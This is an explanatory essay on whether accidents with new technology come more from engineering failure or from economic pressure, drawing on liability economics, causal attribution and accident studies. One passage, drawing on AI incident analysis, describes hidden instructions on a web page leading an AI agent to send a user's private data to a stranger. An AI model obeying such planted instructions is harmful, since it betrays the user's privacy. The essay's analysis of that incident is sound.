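# Are accidents with new technology caused more by engineering failure or by economic pressure?

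## What does it mean to blame an accident on economics rather than engineering?

A technological accident is a harmful event that arises from making or running a machine, plant or computer system, such as a refinery fire, a bridge collapse or the loss of a spacecraft. People who study these accidents have long disagreed about their main cause. Some blame engineering, meaning that the designers made a mistake or did not know enough. Others blame economics, meaning that an organisation saved money or time on safety, often while somebody else paid for the damage. The cause affects the remedy, because research and testing can supply missing knowledge, but countering economic pressure may require changing who pays for the damage.

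An invented case shows how one accident can have both an engineering explanation and an economic one. A chemical plant upstream of a small town has a storage tank with an old relief valve that would cost $40,000 to replace. The maintenance engineer thinks the valve will last another year, so the plant manager, who is short of money, puts off replacing it. In August the valve jams and the tank bursts, killing two workers and spilling solvent into the river. The company pays a fine and rebuilds the tank, while the town pays to dredge the river and dig new wells.

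An engineer who examines the wreck will report that corrosion jammed the valve sooner than anyone at the plant had predicted. An accountant who reads the budget will report that the tank would have had a new valve by August if the manager had not wanted to save $40,000, and that the bill for the damage to the river went to people who had no say in the matter. Both reports are correct, because corrosion explains why the valve jammed and the budget explains why a corroded valve was still on the tank. So someone who blames this accident on economics rather than engineering cannot sensibly be denying that the valve failed, and must mean one of several other things.

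### The terms

In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines an *accident* as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, such as a death, a polluted river or a failed mission. An earlier definition of hers, which the safety researcher Peter Ladkin quotes, adds that the event is "not necessarily unexpected". A burst tank is still an accident if the plant manager knew the valve could jam, so calling it one does not clear anyone of blame.

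An *engineering failure* is a design, component, program or procedure that did not do what its makers expected, because of error or missing knowledge. Engineers use "failure" in several ways. *Failure* (Del Frate, 2014) traces the distinction between breaking and not doing the job to the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which had one law for a house that falls down and another for a boat that leaks. The leaking boat may be in perfect condition. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) also counts a structure as a failure if it stays standing but does not perform as its owner, designer or builder intended.

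A system can also cause an accident when none of its parts has broken. Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the runway, whenever the plane was in the air. The plane hydroplaned on landing, so the software registered it as still airborne and kept the reversers blocked, and the plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. Under the wider definition above, this is still an engineering failure, because the makers had not expected the software to disable the reversers on a plane that had already landed.

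*Economic pressure* is any push to save money or time, or to keep up with rivals, that makes an organisation do less for safety than it otherwise would. A tight budget that does not reduce safety work does not count.

*Production pressure* is pressure to meet output or schedule targets, and it doesn't require a profit motive. *Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007) describes a hospital where the anaesthetist for a routine session of electroconvulsive therapy called in sick. To avoid a delay, the staff pressed a colleague who was already supervising three operations to step in. He felt rushed, took the wrong vial and gave a longer-acting muscle relaxant than he intended, so the team had to support the patient's breathing for about half an hour. Carayon suspects that part of the pressure came from the doctor's own sympathy for the patient. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*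 (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA, which has no shareholders, gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to the launch of the next space-station module. Such hurry counts as economic pressure when it makes work less safe, but it isn't evidence that profit was to blame.

An *externality* is a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither carry it out nor agreed to bear the cost. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, gives the standard example of a polluter that weighs its own costs and profits but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the lost tourist trade. Because the polluter counts less than the full cost of production, it produces too much. A firm that leaves out the harm its accidents do to others will likewise spend too little on safety.

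*Cleanup cost* is the cost of making a site or system safe after use or after an accident. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Cleanup Costs & Environmental Disposal Liabilities* (2026), an accounting guide from the US Treasury, includes decontamination, decommissioning, restoration and monitoring after closure. Much of this cost falls due only when the equipment stops running. In the guide's example, a federal agency buys equipment for $300,000 that will run for three years and leave $120,000 in cleanup costs. The agency records a liability of $40,000 each year, before receiving any money for the work. A private owner in the same position might go out of business before it has to pay for the cleanup.

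Cleanup cost is an externality when no law makes the firm responsible for it, or when the firm cannot pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law holds past and current owners and operators financially responsible when hazardous substances escape from their sites.

### Four things that "cutting corners" can mean

Some numbers help to separate the cases. Suppose a burst tank costs $10 million in all, of which $2 million falls on the company and $8 million on the workers' families and the town. (Any such sum puts a price on two deaths, which many readers will dislike. Nothing below depends on the exact figure.)

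The manager may be deliberately trading lives for money. Suppose the old valve adds a 1 in 500 chance of a burst, which makes the expected harm $20,000, and the new valve costs $40,000. The manager knows this and decides to run the risk. Engineers make trades of this kind, monstrous as they sound, whenever they stop adding safety features. Ermer (2008), in *Understanding Technological Failure*, points out that the profession's codes require engineers to hold safety paramount, but in practice they balance it against other goods because time and money run out. Ermer objects less to the trade itself than to how often the process is hidden from the people at risk.

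The manager may instead be moving a cost onto outsiders. If the added chance of an accident is 1 in 100, the expected harm is now $100,000. The new valve is then worth buying for everybody taken together, but not for the company, whose own share of the harm is $20,000.

A misjudgment can look the same from outside. If the true chance of a burst is 1 in 10 but the manager believes it is 1 in 1,000, the company thinks its expected loss is $2,000 when it is $200,000, five times the price of the valve, and an actual burst might ruin the company. Bob Bea, an engineering professor at Berkeley who has studied 630 disasters, leans toward this explanation. In Claims Journal's *Technology’s Disasters Fueled by Hubris, Ignoring Safety Warnings* (2010), he blames disasters on hubris, arrogance and indolence, not "an evil empire".

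Finally, managers can gain at their own firm's expense. This manager knows the chance is 1 in 10, but earns a bonus for keeping to the year's budget and expects to change jobs before the valve fails. The shareholders lose along with the town. Economists speak of *moral hazard* when, as Helbling puts it, decision-makers pursue their own benefit without bearing the full consequences, because others lack the information to hold them to account.

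| What the manager is doing | True added chance of a burst | Expected loss to everyone | Company's share | Would the manager buy the valve if the company had to pay for all the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading lives for money | 1 in 500 | $20,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Moving a cost onto outsiders | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Misjudging the risk | 1 in 10 (manager believes 1 in 1,000) | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | No, because the manager would expect a loss of only $10,000 |
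| Gaining at the firm's expense | 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | No, unless the owners also change the bonus |

The town pays in every row, but making the company pay the full cost would change the decision only where the company is shifting a cost onto outsiders. So a publicly funded cleanup is, by itself, rather weak evidence about why an accident happened. The rows can overlap. A manager who put the chance at 1 in 200 would be badly wrong about it, but would still buy the valve if the company had to pay for everything.

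### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that economics causes disasters may be making any of three claims.

The *presence claim* is that economic pressure is present in most disasters. To establish it, someone would have to count how often such pressure appears in a fair sample of accident investigations. A good deal of material already points this way. Understanding Society's blog post *Sources of technology failure* (2023), which draws on studies of refinery explosions, air crashes and drilling accidents, names relentless cost containment and a weak commitment to safety across the enterprise as two problems that turn up in a great many of them.

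Economic pressure is also present where nothing goes wrong. In a survey that Carayon cites, 49% of anaesthetists had seen a colleague pressed to work in a way they considered unsafe, yet the great majority of anaesthetics presumably ended well. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat* lists frequent project overruns and over-optimistic deadlines among the signs of production pressure, and a fair share of all large projects would show these signs. The claim that pressure was present before an accident could therefore easily be true and still be little evidence of what caused it.

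The *necessity claim* is that most disasters would not have happened without economic pressure. Supporting it requires evidence about what would have happened without that pressure. In a single case, the best evidence would be a record that someone proposed a safeguard and managers refused it because of cost or schedule, and a test showing that the safeguard would have worked. For the burst tank, that would be the budget memo and a test in which a new valve works under the same conditions. If new valves of that type also jam, the postponement made no difference. To support the claim about most disasters, researchers would have to compare similar organisations under different degrees of pressure.

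The answer also depends on what counts as economic pressure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as a disaster that happened when competitive pressure was low, since the space race had faded. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*, a review of James Chiles's book *Inviting Disaster*, describes the same accident as one in which cost and deadline pressures kept technical problems from being solved. Both can be right, because economic pressure can come from a launch schedule as well as from a rival. Challenger can therefore support the necessity claim while counting against theories that blame accidents on competition between firms.

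The strongest claim by far is the *cost-shifting claim*, that the main cause of disasters is firms' ability to pass the cost to others. Its defenders would have to show that accidents become rarer when firms must pay for the harm, with the technology and the quality of management held fixed. Because they call cost-shifting the main cause, they would also have to show that its effect is larger than that of ignorance, misjudgment and other causes. State-run disasters are a problem for this claim. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the Chernobyl reactor and the anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, and neither site belonged to a firm. Defenders could respond with Ermer's observation that those in control under any political system have an incentive to place risks on people with little representation, but their claim would then be about power rather than firms.

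### Who has held which view

Engineers who study failed designs have mostly treated accidents as lessons. Henry Petroski, who taught engineering and history at Duke University, described a design as a hypothesis that failure can disprove (quoted in Ermer). But he also considered the role of money. In a lecture that Northwestern University (2012) reported, he recalled that John Roebling gave his Niagara Bridge of the 1850s weight, stiffness, stays and trusses. He said that decades of success then persuaded later engineers, some of whom wanted to cut costs, that they could safely pare the design down, and they continued until they arrived at the Tacoma Narrows bridge.

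Sociologists of disaster look beyond the broken part to the organisation around it. Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018) credits Charles Perrow, Diane Vaughan, Kathleen Tierney and Andrew Hopkins with showing how much the organisation matters. Perrow is best known for the theory that some complex systems will produce accidents however hard people try. Writing after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Perrow (2011) held both that failures are inevitable and that businesses often have economic incentives not to try very hard to play it safe. A rival school studies "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributes their safety to good organisation. Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic and the rival school too simple. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen modelled how pressure to save money and effort moves everyday practice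 toward the limit of safe operation.

Economists start by asking who pays for the harm. Arthur Pigou proposed a tax on polluters equal to the harm they do to others. Ronald Coase argued that the affected parties could sometimes settle the matter by bargaining, provided that property rights are clear and bargaining takes little time or money. Economists who study liability apply this reasoning to accidents and ask whether the law gives the party who could have prevented the harm a reason to do so. The idea is old, since the Babylonian shipbuilder in Del Frate's example had to rebuild the leaky boat at his own expense.

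Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) applied both explanations to artificial intelligence, in separate chapters. Under "AI race" they argued that competition undercuts safety, citing the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Bhopal gas leak as precedents. Under "organizational risks" they argued that accidents happen even without competitive pressure, and that AI is harder to make safe than a nuclear reactor because it is less well understood, even by its makers. They gave more weight to competition, and thought that if AI ever caused an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason would be that nobody had managed to stop the race.

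## Can one cause of an accident be called bigger than another?

Anyone who says that economic pressure causes more accidents than engineering failure is comparing the size of two causes. This is easy when each cause produces separate accidents. If brake failure causes 30 crashes a year and ice causes 10, brake failure is the bigger cause. But if a corroded valve and a tight budget together cause a tank to burst, it is not obvious how much of the accident is due to each.

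### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

Suppose a safety agency has tracked many chemical plants for many years and recorded these (invented) accident rates per 10,000 operating years.

| | No cost pressure | Cost pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No design flaw | 1 | 2 |
| Design flaw | 2 | 10 |

If the plants differ in no other way, correcting the flaw in those with both problems would lower their accident rate from 10 to 2, so the flaw accounts for 80% of their accidents. Removing the cost pressure instead would also lower the rate from 10 to 2, so the pressure accounts for 80% as well, and the two shares add up to 160%.

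The extra 60% comes from double counting. On the simplest reading, one of the ten accidents would have happened anyway, one needed only the flaw, one needed only the pressure, and seven needed both. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, sort lung cancers among smokers who worked with asbestos in the same way. Correcting the flaw would prevent eight accidents, and so would lifting the pressure, but seven of those are the same accidents, so doing both would prevent nine. Since the second remedy prevents only one more accident, a plant that can afford only one should choose the cheaper, regardless of which cause is thought more to blame.

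A single accident can have several causes, so the shares of accidents attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005) make the same point about disease in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. They describe an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors already accounted for most cancers, which left much less than 40% for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because the sum of the shares has no upper limit. Likewise, if engineers' errors account for 80% of collapses, economic pressure can still account for more than 20%.

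Shares that add up to 100% require a rule for dividing the joint cases. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, work out the result of splitting them equally. For the plants above, their formula assigns 45% to the flaw, 45% to the pressure and 10% to the background. The equal split is a judgment about fairness, so accident rates cannot confirm or refute it. Courts sometimes judge differently. In a British case that Luo and colleagues cite, about a cancer caused by asbestos, the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to exposure at work, although that exposure had raised the claimant's risk by only about 18%.

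### When a ranking makes sense

If plants with the flaw but no cost pressure had 4 accidents instead of 2, and the other numbers stayed the same, the flaw would be the bigger cause in the sense that removing it would prevent more accidents. In plants with both problems, correcting the flaw would still prevent 80% of accidents, but lifting the pressure would prevent only 60%. The equal split also gives the flaw a larger share, 55% compared with 35% for the pressure. The difference arises entirely because the flaw causes more accidents on its own than the pressure does.

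The philosopher Robert Northcott argues in *Comparing apples with oranges* (2005) that one cause can be stronger than another only if at least one of them can produce some of the effect by itself. He quotes an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting bricks, but if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it is absurd to compare volumes of brick and mortar. There is no wall unless both men work. Likewise, if flaws and cost pressure only ever caused accidents together, neither could be the bigger cause.

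Northcott rejects a stricter condition, which he attributes to the philosopher Elliott Sober, that the two causes must be measurable in a common unit. Suppose a man calls his dog just as a gust of wind blows it toward him. Calls and gusts have no common unit, but we can still ask how far the dog would have moved with only one of them. So the difference in kind between corrosion and budgets doesn't prevent us from ranking them.

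Causes are hard to rank because a ranking holds only for the population in which someone measured it. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds white corn, will think it comes from diet. In the same way, if every plant in an industry is under cost pressure, only the plants' designs can explain why some have 2 accidents and others have 10, and the pressure won't show up as a cause. If all the plants share one flawed design and their finances differ, the flaw won't show up.

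### Where investigators stop asking why

An investigator usually has one wreck and no table of rates, and works backward from the damage. The burst tank can be traced to the corroded valve, then to the manager's postponement, and perhaps then to owners who cut the maintenance budget because a rival had cut its prices. Every step can be true, and the verdict depends on where the investigator stops. Budget decisions are usually made before parts break, so an investigator who stops early will tend to report an engineering failure or a human error, while one who keeps going will nearly always find economic pressure.

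People looking for the cause of an accident often stop at whatever changed last. Rothman and Greenland point out that people think of the switch as the cause of a light coming on, although the wiring and the bulb are just as necessary, because the switch is normally the last part to act. People also often stop at a broken rule. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argues that this is far too easy, because an investigator will have little trouble finding somebody who broke one. Workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule.

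It is more defensible to stop tracing causes at a point where somebody could do something. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, take this approach to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on the world themselves. In one example, hidden instructions on a web page cause an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could have filtered the agent's inputs better, and someone could have blocked the page. When a factor fits more than one category, Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose the one that best helps them find a remedy. This is sensible for prevention, but it makes the recorded cause depend partly on who is reading the report, because a valve maker and a financial regulator can do different things about the same burst tank.

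The choice of theory also affects which causes an investigator looks for. In 2010 the Norwegian research institute SINTEF applied six theories of accidents to a gas blow-out beneath the Snorre A oil platform. One theory focuses on missing barriers, another on information that failed to reach the right people, and another on conflicts between safety and other goals, so what counts as a root cause differs from one theory to the next.

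### Hindsight and the famous cases

Suppose 1,000 plant managers each put off buying a $40,000 valve, and each old valve adds a 1 in 500 chance that the plant's tank will burst. About two tanks will burst. Investigators at those plants will find a memo in which the manager refused to spend $40,000 on a safety device, and it will look damning. The other plants have about 998 similar memos, but nobody has a reason to look for them. Buying every valve would have cost $40 million and prevented about two accidents that cost perhaps $10 million each.

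Perhaps the managers should have bought the valves anyway, but the memo isn't enough to establish that. All engineering trades cost against safety at some point, so there will be a decision not to spend more behind almost any accident. After a disaster, that decision looks like corner-cutting even if it was reasonable at the time.

Warnings raise the same difficulty. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes an incubation period before a disaster, in which organisations filter out or fail to recognise warning signals. The warning that mattered is easy to pick out afterwards, but to judge the people who missed it, we would need to know how many similar warnings had come to nothing. Rasmussen adds that the relevant facts may be spread over several departments. His diagram of the 1987 ferry capsizing off Zeebrugge connects decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger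 numbers and scheduling. An analyst with this diagram can easily see how the decisions combined, but the people who made them did not have this overview.

The most frequently cited accidents are a further selection, some famous for their death toll and others because a court or an inquiry revealed an embarrassing document. A collapse with a cause that nobody had thought of may teach engineers more, but it gives reporters no one to blame. This probably biases the list of famous disasters toward economic pressure. There is also some bias the other way, because a technical investigator may have no access to the budget and no instruction to ask for it.

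### What the tallies have found

Counting causes over many accidents reduces the influence of the famous ones. The standard count for buildings and bridges is a Swiss survey, Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976). It examined about 800 cases supplied by insurance companies and separated sudden failures, such as collapses, from unsatisfactory conditions, such as heavy cracking. Hauser (1979) reviewed the survey for writers of building codes in *Lessons From European Failures*. He reported that few structures fail in use, and attributed failures to natural influences together with mistakes in planning or construction. Love (2011) cites the survey for the finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90% of structural failures.

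*Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (US National Academies, 1991) likewise suggests that as many as 90% of structural failures may be due to human error. This figure is the report committee's opinion, not a count, and it contrasts human error with "catastrophic natural events". Human error here includes both an engineer miscalculating a beam and a developer skipping an inspection to save a week, so the 90% figure can't be used to compare engineering with economics.

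Rasmussen notes that reviews of accidents in general often arrive at a similar figure, with human error a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. He thinks this largely reflects how easy it is to find a broken rule, and that investigators normally find several errors because hazardous plants have several layers of defence. In his view, court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl show organisations moving toward an accident under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive environment. His objection to the figure seems right. The four disasters are weaker support for his own explanation, competitive pressure, because they are famous cases of the kind that hindsight distorts, and the Soviet operators of Chernobyl had no commercial rivals.

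Later schemes record organisational causes as well as operator errors. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which, as Ezell and colleagues describe it, has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Investigators can code one crash at every level. Research on structural safety has also moved toward a "system approach", which Ren (2023) connects with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's "new view" of human error, in which an error is a symptom of deeper trouble. Ezell and colleagues observe that existing AI incident databases do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes, partly because reporting is voluntary and developers usually keep sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, to themselves.

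Even a careful tally of this kind can support the presence claim but not the necessity claim. Someone coding the ten accidents at the plants with both problems would tick "design flaw" and "cost pressure" for all ten, though removing either problem would have prevented only eight. Testing the necessity claim requires the statistical studies of firms' finances.

### Four tests for a single case

For individual accidents, four questions go some way toward separating the explanations. Each is about what people knew and did before the accident.

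*Did anyone know of the hazard?* The best evidence is a dated document with some estimate of the risk. Cranfield University's *bridging the risk gap* reports that 98% of the risks behind critical events were knowable, and that fundamental knowledge was lacking for only 2%. But this judgment was made after the events, and a risk can be knowable without anyone in the organisation having recognised it.

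An investigator has to establish whether a remedy was available and would have worked, and compare its cost with the harm that people could reasonably have expected at the time.

*Did someone decline the safeguard to save money or time?* It may instead be missing because nobody thought of it, or because an engineer sincerely believed it was useless. A manager may also have decided against the valve to buy a fire alarm, which is a choice between two safety measures.

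*Who bore the loss?* The useful figure is the share of the loss the firm expected to bear when it made the decision. Damages that a court imposes after a disaster can't explain the earlier choice if nobody at the firm had imagined them.

| Hazard known? | Affordable remedy? | Declined to save money or time? | Who expected to bear the loss? | What the answers favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Any answer | Anyone | Engineering failure through missing knowledge |
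| Yes | No | Any answer | Anyone | A decision to accept the risk of running the system at all |
| Yes | Yes | No | Anyone | Error or poor organisation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly the firm | Economic pressure, probably with misjudgment or managers acting against the firm's interest |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly outsiders | Economic pressure, possibly with cost-shifting |

Economic pressure can still be a cause of an accident when the firm did not know about the hazard. A firm may be unaware that its valves are corroding because it refused to pay for an inspection. The four questions then apply to the inspection: whether anyone knew that valves of that age needed checking, what a check would have cost, why the firm refused it, and who stood to lose if the valves were bad.

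## Why would a firm underspend on safety when accidents are so expensive?

BP's 2010 oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico cost the company around $40 billion, when the whole company was worth about $120 billion. Three years later its shares were still 25% below their earlier price. BP had already lost billions over the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. In *Risky Rewards*, a study of bonuses in dangerous industries, Hopkins and Maslen remark that BP's failure to spend more on controlling these hazards looks economically irrational, "at least in hindsight". This is a problem for anyone who blames accidents on economic pressure, because a firm that cared only about money should apparently have spent more on safety.

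Safety spending can look too low partly because we judge it in hindsight. Before the accident, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $40 billion disaster justifies spending only about $4 million a year to prevent it. A firm underspends if it buys less safety than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

### How much care is worth buying

Economists usually assume that each extra dollar spent on care buys less safety than the one before. These invented figures illustrate this for the tank discussed earlier, which would cost $10 million in all if it burst.

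| Yearly spending on care | Chance of a burst that year | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| $40,000 | 0.25% | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| $60,000 | 0.15% | $15,000 | $75,000 |

The second $20,000 is worth spending because it lowers the expected harm by $25,000, but the third is not because it lowers it by only $10,000. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the general rule in the survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm, the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h.

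At that level the tank still has a 1 in 400 chance of bursting each year, so some tanks will burst even if every firm pays for all the harm it causes and nobody misjudges anything.

The American judge Learned Hand stated nearly the same test in a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. But the bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before, and nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that a party owes a precaution when

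B < PL

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so to match the table P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Hand put no figures on any of the three. He ruled that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But he also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The bargee must be able to go ashore at times, even though a barge will occasionally sink while he is away.

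Hand's test belongs to the law of *negligence*, under which a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than it should have. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. According to Shavell, courts mostly apply negligence and reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. In theory, a firm that can pay will spend $40,000 a year on the tank under either rule. Under strict liability, it bears the total in the last column, so it chooses the level of spending that makes that total smallest. Under negligence, it spends $40,000 because that is the least it can spend and still avoid paying damages.

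The company bears the remaining $25,000 of expected harm under strict liability, while the town bears it under negligence. Suppose the plant earns $50,000 a year before any spending on care. Under strict liability the owner would close it, since $40,000 for care and $25,000 in expected damages come to $65,000. Under negligence the owner keeps it open and makes $10,000 a year, leaving the town with the expected loss of $25,000. So a firm can shift costs onto outsiders even when it takes all the care the law requires.

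Negligence law also can enforce only precautions that a court can check. A court can find out whether a tank had a relief valve, but it would struggle to establish how attentively the operators watched the gauges.

### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Everything so far assumes that the firm can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzes the case where it can't. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that brings a $30,000 judgment, because either would take everything they have.

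Suppose a chemical firm has assets of $100 million and could cause an accident costing $1,000 million. A new control system would cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. That would reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million a year, saving society $8 million for $3 million. But the firm can lose no more than its $100 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from $1 million to $0.2 million. It declines to spend $3 million to save $0.8 million, even though it has judged the risk correctly and even if its engineers know how to prevent the accident.

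Under strict liability, a firm would need assets of more than $375 million before the control system paid for itself. Under negligence, $300 million would be enough, because a firm that installs the system owes nothing even if the accident happens. Shavell showed that the problem is generally milder under negligence, but it is still severe for a firm with $100 million.

Such a firm will also enter businesses it should stay out of. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. In the chemical example, running the plant without the control system creates $10 million a year in expected harm, of which the firm bears $1 million. The firm would run it this way for a profit of $2 million a year.

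Insurance is unlikely to close the gap unless the law requires it, because a firm with little to lose has little reason to buy it. Full cover at the 1% risk would cost at least $10 million a year, and nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would not have borne itself.

If the law does require insurance, the effect depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that could check for the control system might lower the premium from $10 million to $2 million, and the firm would install the system to save the $8 million. An insurer that couldn't check would charge the same either way. The firm would have even less reason to be careful, because the policy would also protect its own $100 million. Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to check for equipment than for good conduct, such as thorough training of a nuclear plant's operators.

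Researchers have tested this theory on firms that can avoid paying for their cleanups. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose systems could do more harm than it could pay for.

### Why rich firms may underspend too

Limited assets can't explain BP's accidents, since BP lost $40 billion and survived. But a rich firm may still avoid paying if nobody can connect the harm to it.

Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50%. Suppose 100 people in a district would get a certain cancer anyway, and a factory's emissions add 40 cases. The chance that any one patient's illness came from the factory is 29%, so the factory pays nothing for the 40 cancers it caused. If its emissions had added 150 cases, the chance would be 60% and it would pay for all 250. Shavell describes an alternative that courts have sometimes adopted,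 in which the firm pays a share of every claim equal to the probability that it was responsible. In the first case, the factory would then pay the cost of 40 cancers, which matches the harm it caused.

Some harm never reaches a court. If victims identify a polluter one time in four, the polluter expects to pay for a quarter of the harm it causes, and a court would have to award four times the harm to restore its incentive to prevent it. Delay makes this worse, because a worker who falls ill twenty years after breathing in a chemical may have had several employers since, and some of them may no longer exist.

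Customers could in principle make up for weak courts by refusing to buy dangerous products, but only if they can recognise the danger. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that would reduce accident losses by $100. If buyers understand this, they will pay $25 more for the saw, and the manufacturer will fit the guard. If they don't, fitting the guard makes the saw more expensive without making buyers willing to pay more for it.

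If buyers know how dangerous chainsaws are on average but can't tell which makers' saws are safer, no maker can charge extra for safety. In Shavell's model, without liability, makers then spend nothing on it.

Rich firms also employ managers like the one who expected to change jobs before the valve failed, and such a manager will probably leave in time. Suppose a cut in maintenance doubles the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% a year. A manager who makes the cut and leaves after two years has a 96% chance of leaving before a disaster, and will have reported higher profits in the meantime. Hopkins and Maslen think this explains much of BP's apparent irrationality. BP judged its managers on each year's results, but a firm can underinvest in safety for many years without causing a disaster.

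At the time of both accidents, BP's bonuses also rewarded mainly output and low costs. Their safety component depended largely on injury counts, which mostly reflect falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that hurt one worker at a time. These counts reveal almost nothing about corrosion or leaks, which can blow up a refinery. Texas City had many dangerous gas releases every year, which BP could have included in the bonus formula but didn't.

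Hopkins and Maslen complicate the economic explanation by reporting that many managers did not understand the difference between the two kinds of safety, or assumed that a plant with few falls would also have few explosions. BP might have made this mistake about how refineries fail whatever its bonus scheme, but paying people for low injury counts gave them little reason to find it.

In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins studied whether bonuses influence decisions at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining, using documents, observation and interviews with senior managers. They report discomfort with the idea that money might sway decisions about safety. They conclude that bonuses change priorities all the same, partly because people want approval and recognition for their contribution, and take a small bonus as criticism whatever its dollar value.

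This is decent evidence that bonuses direct managers' attention, but it can't show how many accidents a different bonus would have prevented. The researchers picked the companies to cover a range of arrangements rather than at random, and they had no data on national oil companies, where incentives may differ.

After Texas City, an independent panel recommended tying a significant part of refinery managers' pay to the prevention of major accidents. By 2012 safety determined 30% of the annual bonus of BP's top executives, and the measures included leaks as well as injuries. With any such scheme, people may improve the measures without reducing the hazard. E&MJ's *Why Miners Report or Do Not Report Safety Relevant Information*, a trade-journal article on safety assessments at five mining companies, found that four of them offered every miner a reward if nobody at the mine reported an injury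 for a period such as a month. If one miner reported a broken finger, all the others would lose the reward too.

### What pushes firms toward safety

A firm that is seen to harm its customers can lose them quickly. Polinsky and Shavell give several examples. After seven people died in 1982 from taking contaminated Tylenol capsules, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996, when *E. coli* in its products killed one person and made sixty ill. Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a government study later found that the drivers were at fault. Customers evidently respond to perceived danger, whether or not it is real. They also reward safety. Cirrus became the leading maker of small four-seat aircraft partly by fitting a parachute that can lower the whole plane to the ground.

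Polinsky and Shavell argue that for widely sold products, market forces and safety regulation already give firms most of their incentive to make products safe, so the threat of lawsuits adds little. Makers of small aircraft spent about nine times as much on liability claims and legal defence in 1986 as in 1976, yet the fatal accident rate fell no faster than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to more than 200, but the vaccine did not change.

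These results fit the view that customers and regulators had already secured most of the safety available, but they fit equally well with the view that makers didn't know how to make the product much safer at a reasonable price. Accident rates also depend on other things that changed in the same years. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) defend the argument against strong criticism from the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky.

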